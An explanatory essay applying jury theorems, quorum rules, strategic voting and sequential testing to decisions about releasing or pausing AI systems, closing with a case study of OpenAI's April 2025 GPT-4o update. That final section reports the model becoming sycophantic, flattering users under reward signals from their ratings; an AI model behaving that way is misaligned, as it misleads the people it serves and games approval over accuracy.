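# When collective decisions about releasing or pausing risky AI correct errors better than centralized control

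## Why a group can judge better than its members, and when it judges worse

The company that builds a powerful AI system usually decides whether to release it to the public. Governments, outside testers, expert panels and ordinary users sometimes have a say too, before or after the release, and people disagree about how much say they should have. Part of that disagreement is political, since people can claim a voice in decisions that affect them whether or not they would decide well. Another part is about which way of deciding is right more often. Mathematicians have studied this second question since the eighteenth century, mostly with courtroom juries in mind. Their results, called jury theorems, relate a group's size and its members' competence and independence to the chance that its vote is correct.

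In its simplest form, the decision is whether or not to release a system. A wrongful release means releasing a system, or leaving it available, when its harms outweigh its benefits. A wrongful pause means withholding, withdrawing or delaying a system whose benefits outweigh its harms. Developers also have options in between, such as staged access, where selected users get a model before the public does, but two options are enough to show how the theorems work. Under centralized control, one person or body makes a binding decision without needing anyone else's vote or consent. A collective decision depends on the judgments of several deciders, who may combine them by a vote, a veto, a discussion or separate reviews.

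When people say that collective decisions "correct errors", they can mean that the group avoids wrong decisions or that it notices and reverses them afterwards. Avoiding an error depends on how well the deciders judge at the time. Reversing one requires that somebody notices it, that this person has the power to act, and that the decision can still be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Jury theorems are about avoiding errors. They apply to reversal only because the choice to withdraw a system is also a judgment, and the same people looking at the same evidence again will mostly reach the same conclusion.

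### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and that exactly one option is correct. It also assumes that all voters have the same probability of judging correctly, called their competence, and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. If competence is above one half, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

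The calculation is short. Call the number of voters n (an odd number, so that there are no ties) and their competence p. For each number k of correct votes that makes a majority, count the ways of picking k voters out of n, written C(n,k), and multiply by the chance that exactly those k are right and the others wrong. Then add up the results:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

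If five voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. These add up to a 68% chance that the majority is right. With eleven such voters, the chance rises to 75%.

Adding two voters to a group of three changes the result only if the three split two to one and both new voters side with the minority. This can correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one. If each voter's chance of being right, p, is 0.6, the new voters correct a wrong majority 10.4% of the time and overturn a right one 6.9% of the time, so the group's accuracy rises by about three and a half percentage points. The ratio of corrections to new errors is always p to 1 − p, whatever the size of the group, so adding voters helps only when p is above one half. At 0.4, new voters do more harm than good, and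 a group of five is right only 32% of the time. A large group whose members are each right slightly less than half the time is almost certain to be wrong.

Even when its members are more often right than wrong, a small group gains less accuracy than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. A majority vote of eleven independent people who are each right 60% of the time only matches one expert who is right 75% of the time. If such an expert exists and everyone knows who it is, a panel of five is less accurate than the expert alone, and a panel of eleven needs more people to reach the same accuracy. On very hard questions the gain nearly vanishes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) tabulates majority accuracy for small groups, and seven voters who are each right 52.5% of the time are together right only about 55% of the time. When each voter is right 88%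 of the time, three voters reach 96%.

The theorem has the opposite problem with very large groups, whose accuracy it overstates. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that a majority vote among 100,000 people, each with a 0.51 chance of being right, would be correct with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Modern electorates are larger than that, yet they can be wrong about matters of fact. At least one of Condorcet's assumptions must therefore fail in practice, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the failure to the independence assumption.

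### Why voters who never speak can still err together

Secret ballots and separate rooms are not enough to make voters independent, because voters who never influence one another can still make correlated errors if their judgments have common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example from late 2007, when the US housing market was starting to fall. A government that wants to know whether a recession is coming asks a group of economic advisers, bars them from talking to one another, and adopts the majority view. But the advisers all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will miss the crash. The advisers also learned the same theories. Even weather that gives people headaches would make them err on the same days.

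A thought experiment in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) offers an easy test of whether votes are independent. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty, and you learn that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". If the jurors were independent in Condorcet's sense, those votes would not help you predict the eleventh. But you would infer that the evidence was badly misleading, and you would expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. Similarly, if ten reviewers of a release decision have read the same test results from the developer and all missed a danger, we should not expect an eleventh reviewer with the same results to catch it.

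It therefore matters a good deal whether extra deciders bring new evidence or only new readings of the old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run their own test on a patient. Each new doctor adds information, and the group comes closer to Condorcet's ideal, though something about the patient's body could still throw off every test at once. Jurors in a courtroom can add only new readings of the same evidence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, a July 2026 paper that reviews this literature, calls independence perhaps the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to relax, and arguably the one with the largest consequences in real settings.

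### Copying a leader

The oldest simple model of correlation between voters has an opinion leader who does not vote. Each voter copies the leader's judgment with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on his or her own. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the model to work by Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989 and sets out its probabilities.

Suppose five voters and their leader each have a competence of 0.6, and each voter copies the leader half the time. When the leader is right, a voter is right every time he or she copies and 60% of the time otherwise, which averages to 80%. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by judging alone, so the average falls to 30%. A majority of the five is therefore right 94% of the time when the leader is right and 16% of the time when the leader is wrong. Since the leader is right 60% of the time, the group's accuracy is 0.6 × 94%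 + 0.4 × 16%, or about 63%, compared with 68% for five independent voters.

Adding voters does not fix this. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right when the leader is right and wrong when the leader is wrong, so its accuracy approaches the leader's. The table shows the majority's accuracy for each group size, with Condorcet's independent voters for comparison.

| Voters | Independent, competence 0.6 | Independent, competence 0.4 | Competence 0.6, copying half the time |
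|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% | 60% |

With this much copying, groups of about five are the most accurate. The fifty-one voters in the last row formally decide as a group, but they are no more accurate than one person.

Copying does less damage when it is rare. If voters at 0.6 copy less than one time in six, each is still right more than half the time when the leader is wrong, and a large enough group still approaches certainty. Karge proves that the correlation between any two voters equals the square of the copying probability, provided the leader is exactly as competent as the voters. Copying half the time gives a correlation of 0.25, while staying under the one-in-six limit requires a correlation below 0.03, which is very small. With a leader at 0.9, the same five voters who copy half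 the time are right 86% of the time, far more often than they would be independently, though less often than the leader alone. Copying ties the group's accuracy to the leader's, so whether it helps depends on who the leader is.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is equivalent to when its members share common causes. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, the vote share of n voters is only as concentrated as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/γ, however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. At 0.25 the limit is four, and even that overstates the group's accuracy, because the formula measures how much the vote share scatters, not how often the majority is right. In the leader model, a huge group with a correlation of 0.25 is only as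 accurate as one voter.

Correlation between members' errors also makes a unanimous vote less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all fourteen would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. At a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. The panels are synthetic, so these figures do not measure how correlated real AI advisers are, but they do show that unanimity is weak evidence until someone has measured that correlation. An outside observer cannot tell from the vote alone whether the members agree because the answer is obvious or because they all made the same mistake.

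### A large group is only as good as its evidence

Independence is easier to defend if it means independence once the voters' common causes are held fixed. Given the same evidence, theories and weather, economic advisers are independent, because the remaining differences between them are private, such as how well each one slept or how much of a report each one read. Dietrich and Spiekermann adopt this definition, and it is much more believable than Condorcet's. But it makes competence harder to assume, because economists who are right about most recessions may still be more likely wrong than right about a particular one with misleading figures. Condorcet needed voters to be both competent and independent. They are plausibly competent on questions in general, but they become independent only when we fix all the circumstances of a single question, and then they may not be competent.

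In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, a very large group is right less often than one voter chosen at random. Half the problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% on the difficult ones. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time overall. The group gets all the easy problems right but nearly all the difficult ones wrong, so it is right only about 50% of the time.

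The collapse in this example is slow, which matters when designing a committee rather than an election. With 101 voters, the group is still right about 71% of the time. But if competence on difficult problems is 0.3 instead of 0.49, one voter is right 64.5% of the time and a group of eleven only 54%. An AI system with a dangerous ability that no standard test looks for would be a difficult problem in this sense. Every reviewer would see clean results and lean towards release, so adding reviewers would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

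Dietrich and Spiekermann then prove a theorem with weaker and more realistic assumptions. Voters are independent once the common causes are fixed. Their competence varies from problem to problem but tends to exceed one half, so that, for example, a competence of 0.6 comes up at least as often as 0.4, and 0.8 at least as often as 0.2. (The example with 0.99 and 0.49 breaks this rule, since 0.49 comes up half the time and 0.51 never.) Under these assumptions larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the share of easy problems, where competence is above one half, plus half the share of problems where competence is exactly one half. If 80% of the problems are easy and competence is below one half on the rest, the limit is 80%.

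The improvement can be modest. In one example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, a voter's chance of being right is 1, 0.8 or 0.6 on 65% of problems and 0.4, 0.2 or 0 on the other 35%. A single voter is right 57% of the time and a very large group 65%, because voting cancels out only the errors that voters don't share. Dietrich and List's 2004 jury model gives a similar result. Even if the jury is perfectly able, its accuracy can at best approach the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors does not correct for misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind blew onto the crime scene.

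Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that an observer usually cannot tell whether the problem at hand is one of the easy ones. We may see that the evidence leans strongly towards "safe" and expect nearly everyone to vote that way. The voters' competence on this question is then close to either 1 or 0, but we can't know which without already knowing whether the system is safe. A jury theorem can therefore support a policy of asking more people, as a way of doing better over many decisions, but it cannot certify that the majority is right about a single release.

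When adding voters does not help, Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest education and discussion before the vote, because either can turn difficult problems into easy ones (discussion can also spread a mistake, and experiments on that come later). For a release decision, one could also add new kinds of tests. A reviewer who runs a test that nobody has run before adds to the evidence, which raises the limit on how accurate the whole group can be.

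### When members differ in competence

So far we have assumed that all voters are equally competent. But some people know much more about a given AI system than others, and this is the most common argument for leaving the decision to a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. A new member who is weaker than the rest lowers the average competence, but also adds a vote that can help outvote another member's mistake. Either effect can be larger, so adding that member can make the group's judgment better or worse.

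If independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 join the expert at 0.75, and everyone has one equal vote, the group's accuracy is 72% with two of them, 73% with four, 75% with six and 78% with ten. So whoever opens up an expert's decision to a handful of less informed people should expect to lose accuracy at first, even if each newcomer is better than chance. The gain comes later, and only if the newcomers judge independently. It may never come if competence keeps falling towards one half as the group expands. The original members may also get worse, because people in a big body may feel less responsible and put in less effort, a concern also raised in the encyclopedia.

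Votes can also be weighted by competence. If each voter's probability p of being right is known and voters are independent, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. Strnad takes this result from a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. A voter at 0.5 gets no weight, a voter at 0.6 gets about 0.41, and the expert at 0.75 gets 1.10, a little less than the combined weight of three voters at 0.6. If the expert joins eleven voters at 0.6, the expert decides when the eleven split six to five, and otherwise their majority decides. This weighted vote is right 81% of the time. Pure centralized control, with the expert deciding alone, would be right 75% of the time, as would the eleven voting without the expert.

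However, weighting votes correctly requires knowing who is competent and who is copying whom, and mistakes about copying can make the decision much less accurate. Strnad, a law professor who studies online organisations run by members' votes, imagines 3,000 voters who are each right about 52.5% of the time and one who is right 73.1% of the time. If the 3,000 are independent, their collective decision is right 99.7% of the time and the stronger voter hardly matters. If all 3,000 took their view from the same internet post, they amount to one weak voter, and the best decision is to follow the stronger voter, who is right 73% of the time. Someone who still counts 3,000 separate votes will follow the post and be right only 52.5% of the time. Eleven copiers are enough to outweigh the stronger voter if they are counted as independent.

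Not knowing who judges best can also be a reason to include more people. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge better than others but, according to the encyclopedia, holds that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest. In practice, too, an expert thought to be right 75% of the time may be right only 55% of the time on a new kind of system, and a company's own expert may have a stake in the answer. A group whose members are right more than half the time on average is less exposed to a mistake about any one of them. If the members vote independently and the group is very large, its majority is almost certain to be right, even if many members do worse than chance. This is a reason to widen a decision when nobody can check the expert's record, but a much weaker one when someone can check it and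 it is good.

### Whether a release decision can be correct

All of this assumes that voters have a right answer to find. Someone could object that a release decision has none. Whether to release a system that will help many people and may badly hurt a few depends on how much benefit is worth how much risk, who bears the risk, and what people owe to those who never agreed to it. If these questions of value have no correct answers, "competence" means nothing here, and voters are only expressing what they want. Strnad, who assumes a correct answer throughout, concedes that without one a vote adds up preferences instead of pooling information. Karge cites recent work on whether affected people or experts should settle the values of AI systems, in which the lack of a shared truth is one of the doubts about using Condorcet's theorem at all.

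The objection applies to only part of the decision. Jury theorems need a standard that exists before the vote and does not depend on it, but this need not be a moral truth that holds for everyone everywhere. Dietrich points out that shared aims can supply the standard. If everyone in a group wants the cheaper of two day trips, one trip is the correct choice, even if people disagree about which. Similarly, if a developer has promised not to release any model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, there is a correct answer to whether a given model does so, even for people who think the promise too strict or too lax. Often the only problem is that nobody has specified the question. "Is it safe?" can mean "Is it safer than the last model?" or "Is it safe enough to be worth releasing?", so two reviewers who answer differently may not actually disagree.

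So a group can separate the factual parts of a release decision and judge those. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes a premise-based procedure in which the group settles the underlying questions one by one and then derives the conclusion by a rule fixed beforehand. The result can differ from a direct vote. Suppose three reviewers agree to withhold a model if, and only if, it has a dangerous ability and its safeguards are easy to bypass. One reviewer believes both conditions are met, another believes only the first is, and the third believes only the second is. In a direct vote, two of the three favour release. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so by their own rule the group should withhold the model.

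Which procedure is more accurate depends on which questions the reviewers are competent to judge. Suppose each reviewer judges each factual question correctly 60% of the time, independently, and the model has both faults. A single reviewer will then see both faults, and vote to withhold, only 36% of the time. A direct vote of three reviewers is right 30% of the time, and the premise-based procedure 42%. In a very large panel, the direct vote is almost certain to be wrong and the premise-based procedure almost certain to be right. If the model has only one of the faults, so that release is correct, three reviewers do better with the direct vote, by 85% to 77%. The choice of procedure therefore shifts errors between wrongful release and wrongful pause, and how bad each error is is a value judgment that the factual votes can't settle. Dietrich and List warn, using the economy and the climate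 as examples, that where everything affects everything else, it may be unclear which questions should count as premises, and the collective answer can change depending on which are chosen. This applies equally to AI systems.

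## How error costs and delay change the best voting rule

Condorcet's theorem treats every mistake as equally bad, whether a group releases a dangerous system or withholds a harmless one. But a wrongful release can do far more damage than a wrongful pause, so the voting rule that is right most often may not be the best one. A group may do better to pause even when most of its members favour release.

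### How many votes should trigger a pause

In this example, five independent reviewers are each right 60% of the time, whether a system is safe or unsafe. Before they review a new system, everyone agrees that it has a 10% chance of being unsafe, perhaps because one in ten similar systems was. A wrongful release would do 20 times as much harm as a wrongful pause. The quorum is the number of votes needed to trigger an action, here a pause. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the best quorum.

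A 10% chance means that the odds of the system being unsafe start at 1 to 9. If the system is unsafe, each reviewer votes to pause with a probability of 0.6, and if it is safe, with a probability of 0.4. A vote to pause therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote to release divides them by 1.5. After k votes to pause and 5 − k votes to release:

odds of unsafe = (1/9) × 1.5²ᵏ⁻⁵

Releasing has an expected loss of 20 times the chance that the system is unsafe, and pausing has an expected loss of 1 times the chance that it is safe. Pausing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the odds that the system is unsafe are above 1/20, or 0.05. With one vote to pause, the odds are 0.033, so the group should release. With two votes, they are 0.074, so it should pause, although the system is still 93% likely to be safe.

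The table compares the possible quorums. Costs are averages per decision, with a wrongful pause costing 1.

| Votes needed to pause | Chance the system is unsafe at exactly that many votes | Share of unsafe systems that get released | Share of safe systems that get paused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 92% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 66% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 14% | 32% | 32% | 0.92 |
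| 4 | 27% | 66% | 9% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 46% | 92% | 1% | 1.85 |

Pausing every system without consulting the reviewers would give a loss of 0.90, slightly less than under majority rule. The quorum of two gives the right answer only 39% of the time, compared with 68% for the majority. It still has the lowest loss, because it avoids a few serious mistakes by making many minor ones.

For n voters with competence p, the group should pause when

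k > n/2 + ln(prior odds of safe ÷ cost ratio) / (2 ln(p/(1 − p)))

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2.5 − 0.98, or about 1.5. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) credits Ben-Yashar and Nitzan with the general version of this result in 1997. A simple majority is best only if the rarity of unsafe systems and the extra cost of releasing one roughly cancel out. For these five reviewers, that happens when a wrongful release costs between 6 and 13.5 times as much as a wrongful pause. If the two errors cost the same, the group should release even when all five reviewers object, because the system is still more likely safe than not.

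The quorum therefore depends on a value judgment. Someone who thinks a wrongful release is 5 times as bad as a wrongful pause should want a pause to require four votes, and someone who thinks it is 40 times as bad should want it to require one, even if they agree about all the evidence. Their preferred quorums would be closer if the reviewers were more accurate. At a competence of 0.75, each vote triples the odds or divides them by three, and an ordinary majority is again the best rule when a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a wrongful pause.

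All this assumes that more votes are always stronger evidence, but they may not be if someone has captured the voters. *When Consensus Acquits* examines this problem in courts. A captured court and an honest court with an obvious case both produce unanimous verdicts, so the best rule can be to convict when a few judges dissent and acquit when none do. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, had such a rule. A company that picks its own reviewers creates a similar problem, since a unanimous vote to release could mean that the system is safe or that the company chose people who never object.

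### Reviewers who already allow for the costs

In the derivation above, reviewers report what their evidence suggests, and the choice of quorum accounts for error costs. In practice, a reviewer who fears a disaster may vote to pause on a slight suspicion. Marshall and colleagues, who study animal groups, include this behavior in their model. Each decision-maker can make two kinds of error, such as fleeing when there is no predator and staying when there is one, and adjusts its choices to how common predators are and how much each error costs.

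Such a group needs a quorum between the share of members who raise the alarm when there is no threat and the share who raise it when there is one. In a large group, the share of alarms will be close to one of these two values, so any quorum between them separates the two cases. Half the votes is often outside that range. In one of the simulations by Marshall and colleagues, a threat is present 70% of the time and the two errors are equally bad, so each member leans towards raising the alarm. Their settings imply that a member raises it 91% of the time when there is a threat and 64% of the time when there isn't, and is right about 75% of the time overall. Under majority rule, a large group always raises the alarm, so it is right only 70% of the time. With a quorum of three quarters, its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

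The same thing could happen with eleven cautious AI reviewers who each vote to pause 90% of unsafe systems and 60% of safe ones. Under majority rule, they would pause three quarters of safe systems. If a pause needed nine votes, they would pause 12% of safe systems and still catch 91% of unsafe ones.

When wrongful releases do more harm than wrongful pauses, the quorum should be low if reviewers ignore that difference and high if they already vote cautiously because of it. Marshall and colleagues accordingly recommend quorums above half where missing a threat is the worse error. A group that combines cautious voters with a low quorum adjusts for the same risk twice and will pause almost everything. The vote's designer should therefore tell reviewers whether to answer "Is this system unsafe?" or "Should we pause it?", since the right quorum depends on the question.

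In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested quorums on real judgments, using 101 radiologists' separate readings of 182 mammograms whose true cancer status was known. On average, one radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for further tests, but also 34% of those without it. The researchers simulated random groups of radiologists, chose the quorum using half the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five could find 86% of the cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist. With a different quorum, they could cut false alarms to 23% and find about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

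The readers in this study never talked to one another, yet the groups outperformed their best member. But Wolf and colleagues needed many past cases with known answers to set the quorum. Nobody has comparable records for releases of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, so the error rates used to set a quorum for those releases are largely guesses.

### Voting against one's own evidence

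Someone who fears wrongful release above all might require reviewers to approve a release unanimously, but this rule can block most safe systems. Suppose eleven independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and a wrongful release does nine times as much harm as a wrongful pause. If everyone votes honestly, the reviewers release an unsafe system only when all eleven miss the danger, which happens about once in 49 million times, but they also block 91% of safe systems.

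But reviewers who all want a correct decision may still have a reason not to vote honestly. A reviewer who has found a warning sign changes the outcome only if the other ten all vote for release, because otherwise someone else has already blocked it. If those ten are honest, they have ten clean results against her one warning, and the system is almost certainly safe. So she votes for release, against her own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror who reasons the same way under majority rule. She believes the defendant is guilty, imagines her eight colleagues split four to four, and decides that innocence is more likely than she thought. Austen-Smith and Banks published an early analysis of the problem in 1996. Later work generally found that honest voting by everyone is usually not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could improve the group's decision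 by voting differently.

Ignoring every warning is not an equilibrium either. If all eleven reviewers did so, their votes would contain no information, and a reviewer with a warning would have no reason to defer to the others. In equilibrium, reviewers who see a warning vote for release some of the time, 54% with the numbers above. The panel then releases 0.7% of unsafe systems and still blocks 65% of safe ones.

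A rule that requires seven votes out of eleven for a release does better on both counts, letting through 0.2% of unsafe systems and blocking 5% of safe ones. It also gives reviewers no reason to vote against their own findings. A reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when six of the others favour release and four oppose it. If her own result is clean, the evidence is then seven to four for release, which is enough to justify it at these error costs, but if she has found a warning, the evidence is six to five, which is not enough.

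Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, proved that requiring a unanimous verdict to convict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common when jurors vote strategically, even though the rule is meant to protect innocent defendants. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for a further result, that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not shrink towards zero as the jury grows.

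It is less clear how much this matters outside the model. According to the encyclopedia, people may be unable or unwilling to reason this way. They may also value honest voting for its own sake, and in a large group even a weak preference for honesty can outweigh strategic reasons, because one vote rarely decides the outcome. The model also assumes that jurors never talk to each other and that a single dissent acquits the defendant. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts (1997)* instead allows for discussion and mistrials, and finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. A veto over an AI release may therefore work better if it leads to another review than if it is final.

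### What real groups do

People in laboratory groups do vote strategically, but with milder results than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people private clues about which of two possibilities was true. Under unanimity, many participants whose clue pointed to the equivalent of "innocent" voted "guilty", much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But contrary to their theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

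The choice of voting rule matters less when voters can talk beforehand. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without communication, the rules produced clearly different decisions, in the directions theory predicts. Letting participants communicate shrank these differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. So the case against vetoes is strongest when reviewers vote separately without seeing one another's findings.

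People may also change their vote simply because it would decide the outcome. Until 2018, a Louisiana jury could convict with ten votes out of twelve. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) looked at 1,960 trials and found that 17% ended with exactly ten votes to convict, but fewer than 1% with nine, which meant a hung jury. Part of this gap probably arises because a jury with nine votes keeps talking while one with ten can stop. But in the researchers' experiments, people were also more likely to vote for punishment when their vote was the last one needed, even when they saw the same votes from others. They also came to think that the punishment was more deserved. The researchers found no such effect for acquittals.

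In another of their experiments, people held a lone voter more responsible for blocking a conviction than for going along with it. A reviewer who is the only obstacle to a product launch might feel similar pressure. Davenport and Winet suggest hiding each member's vote from the others, so that nobody knows whether their own vote is decisive.

### How long a better decision is worth waiting for

Groups also take time to decide, and a system that is already public may do harm while they do. Suppose one official, who is right 75% of the time, can decide in a day. Five such people voting independently are right 90% of the time, but they need longer to read the evidence and meet. If a wrong verdict costs 100 units, the official's errors cost 25 units on average and the panel's cost 10. If each day of waiting costs an expected 1 unit, the panel is worth waiting for as long as it takes no more than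 about 15 extra days. In general:

longest worthwhile delay = (gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong verdict) ÷ cost of a day's waiting

The expected harm from waiting already accounts for the chance that the system is harmless. For example, a 10% chance of 10 units of harm a day is an expected harm of 1 unit a day.

Adding members soon stops being worth the time. A panel of three is right 84% of the time, which justifies about nine extra days. Expanding it to five justifies another five days or so, and going from five to seven only about three. Copying also reduces the gain. If the five each follow an equally competent leader half the time, as in the earlier model of copying, the panel is right only 81% of the time and justifies less than six extra days.

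The answer changes a lot if harm grows exponentially, as it might when people keep copying a dangerous model or a tool built on it. If waiting causes 1 unit of harm on the first day and the daily harm doubles each day, the total reaches 15 units after four days. If the daily harm doubles every five days, the total takes about eight days to reach 15. With daily doubling, a wrong verdict that does 200 units of harm instead of 100 justifies only about one more day of deliberation. When harm grows this way, appointing the panel and agreeing on its procedure in advance helps more than adding members once the emergency has begun.

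### Irreversible decisions and temporary pauses

A wrong verdict does less harm if someone can reverse it. If a company can notice and correct the mistake within weeks, the harm might be 20 units instead of 100, and the panel would be worth only three extra days of delay. If nobody can ever correct the mistake and the harm is 1,000 units, the panel is worth 150 extra days. By this reasoning, officials should decide reversible questions quickly and take longer over irreversible ones, unless the harm from waiting is also much greater.

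The quorum should also depend on whether a release can be reversed. A wrongful release might be 20 times as harmful as a wrongful pause if the model is downloadable, but only 5 times as harmful if it stays on the company's servers. If the five reviewers with a competence of 0.6 have the same evidence in both cases, two votes should be enough to stop the downloadable release, while stopping the hosted one should take four.

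Waiting before an irreversible step also allows new evidence to arrive. Suppose a month's test would show for certain whether the system is unsafe, and holding back a safe system for that month does a twentieth as much harm as never releasing it. Waiting for the test then has an expected loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.77 for the reviewers' best vote. Most of this gain disappears if the test is unreliable, and all of it disappears if nobody uses the month to learn anything. Pauses can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient whose hospital relied on the system.

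A temporary pause followed by a review can combine an official's speed with a panel's accuracy. In the delay model, a panel that takes 16 days while the system stays available has an expected loss of 26 units, 10 from errors and 16 from waiting. The official deciding alone also has an expected loss of 26, with 25 from errors and 1 from the single day of waiting. If the official instead suspends the system after one day and the panel takes another 15 days to decide whether to restore it, lost benefits replace the harm of waiting during those 15 days. If these benefits are worth 0.2 units a day, the expected loss is 14 units, with 1 from the first day, 3 from the lost benefits and 10 from the panel's errors.

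The suspension is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected harm each day than the benefits it gives up. If the system provides 3 units of benefit a day, the 15-day suspension loses 45 units, and either deciding alone or leaving the system on during the review would result in a smaller total loss. The suspension also doesn't stop copies already on other people's computers. Where it works, it keeps harm from growing exponentially during the review, but the panel may then feel no urgency, so the suspension needs an end date. Since a short wrongful pause does much less harm than a permanent one, it can also have a lower quorum. One objection might be enough to suspend a system for two weeks, even if withdrawing it permanently takes a majority.

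### When to stop gathering evidence

The voting rules so far fix the number of reviewers in advance, which wastes time on obvious cases. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative called sequential testing. Evidence arrives one piece at a time, and each piece changes the odds that the AI is dangerous. After each update, the decision-maker pauses the AI if the odds are high enough, releases it if they are low enough, and otherwise asks for more evidence.

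If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, each verdict multiplies or divides the odds by three. If we start from even odds and stop when one side leads by two votes, the odds in that side's favor are nine to one, so the decision is right 90% of the time. This is as accurate as the fixed panel of five but takes only 3.2 reviewers on average. In five cases out of eight, the first two reviewers agree, so a third isn't needed. Hard cases take longer, and about one in seven of all cases needs more than four reviewers.

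The stopping points can also reflect how harmful each error is. Let α be the acceptable chance of pausing a safe system and β the acceptable chance of releasing an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. Wald's approximate rule is to pause once this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, to release once it falls to β/(1 − α), and to continue in between. If a pause requires a lead of two votes and a release a lead of four, the reviewers pause 11% of safe systems and release 1.1% of unsafe ones. They average about four reviews for an unsafe system and about seven for a safe one, so the extra caution mostly delays safe systems.

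Another review is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more loss from errors than its delay causes. If each review causes the same loss through delay and more reviews are always available, the stopping points stay fixed. If harm is growing, they should move closer together, so that the group decides on weaker evidence as time passes. As with a fixed panel, each review must also add independent evidence.

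In experiments, people are not very good at deciding when to stop gathering evidence. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022) found that people who had to choose in advance how much evidence to buy bought too much. When evidence came step by step, their decisions were less accurate the longer they went on. A later paper from the same project, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), reports that groups under majority rule decided faster and less accurately than groups that needed unanimity. The unanimity groups did better overall, even after subtracting the cost of the extra evidence. Requiring unanimity can help a group decide when to stop, because one doubtful member can keep the group gathering evidence.

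## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: many users' approval against a few testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default AI model in ChatGPT. Users who had tried the update beforehand liked it, but some of the company's testers thought something about it was off, and OpenAI sided with the users. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the launch "the wrong call".

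### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, OpenAI scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as a response's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

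For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

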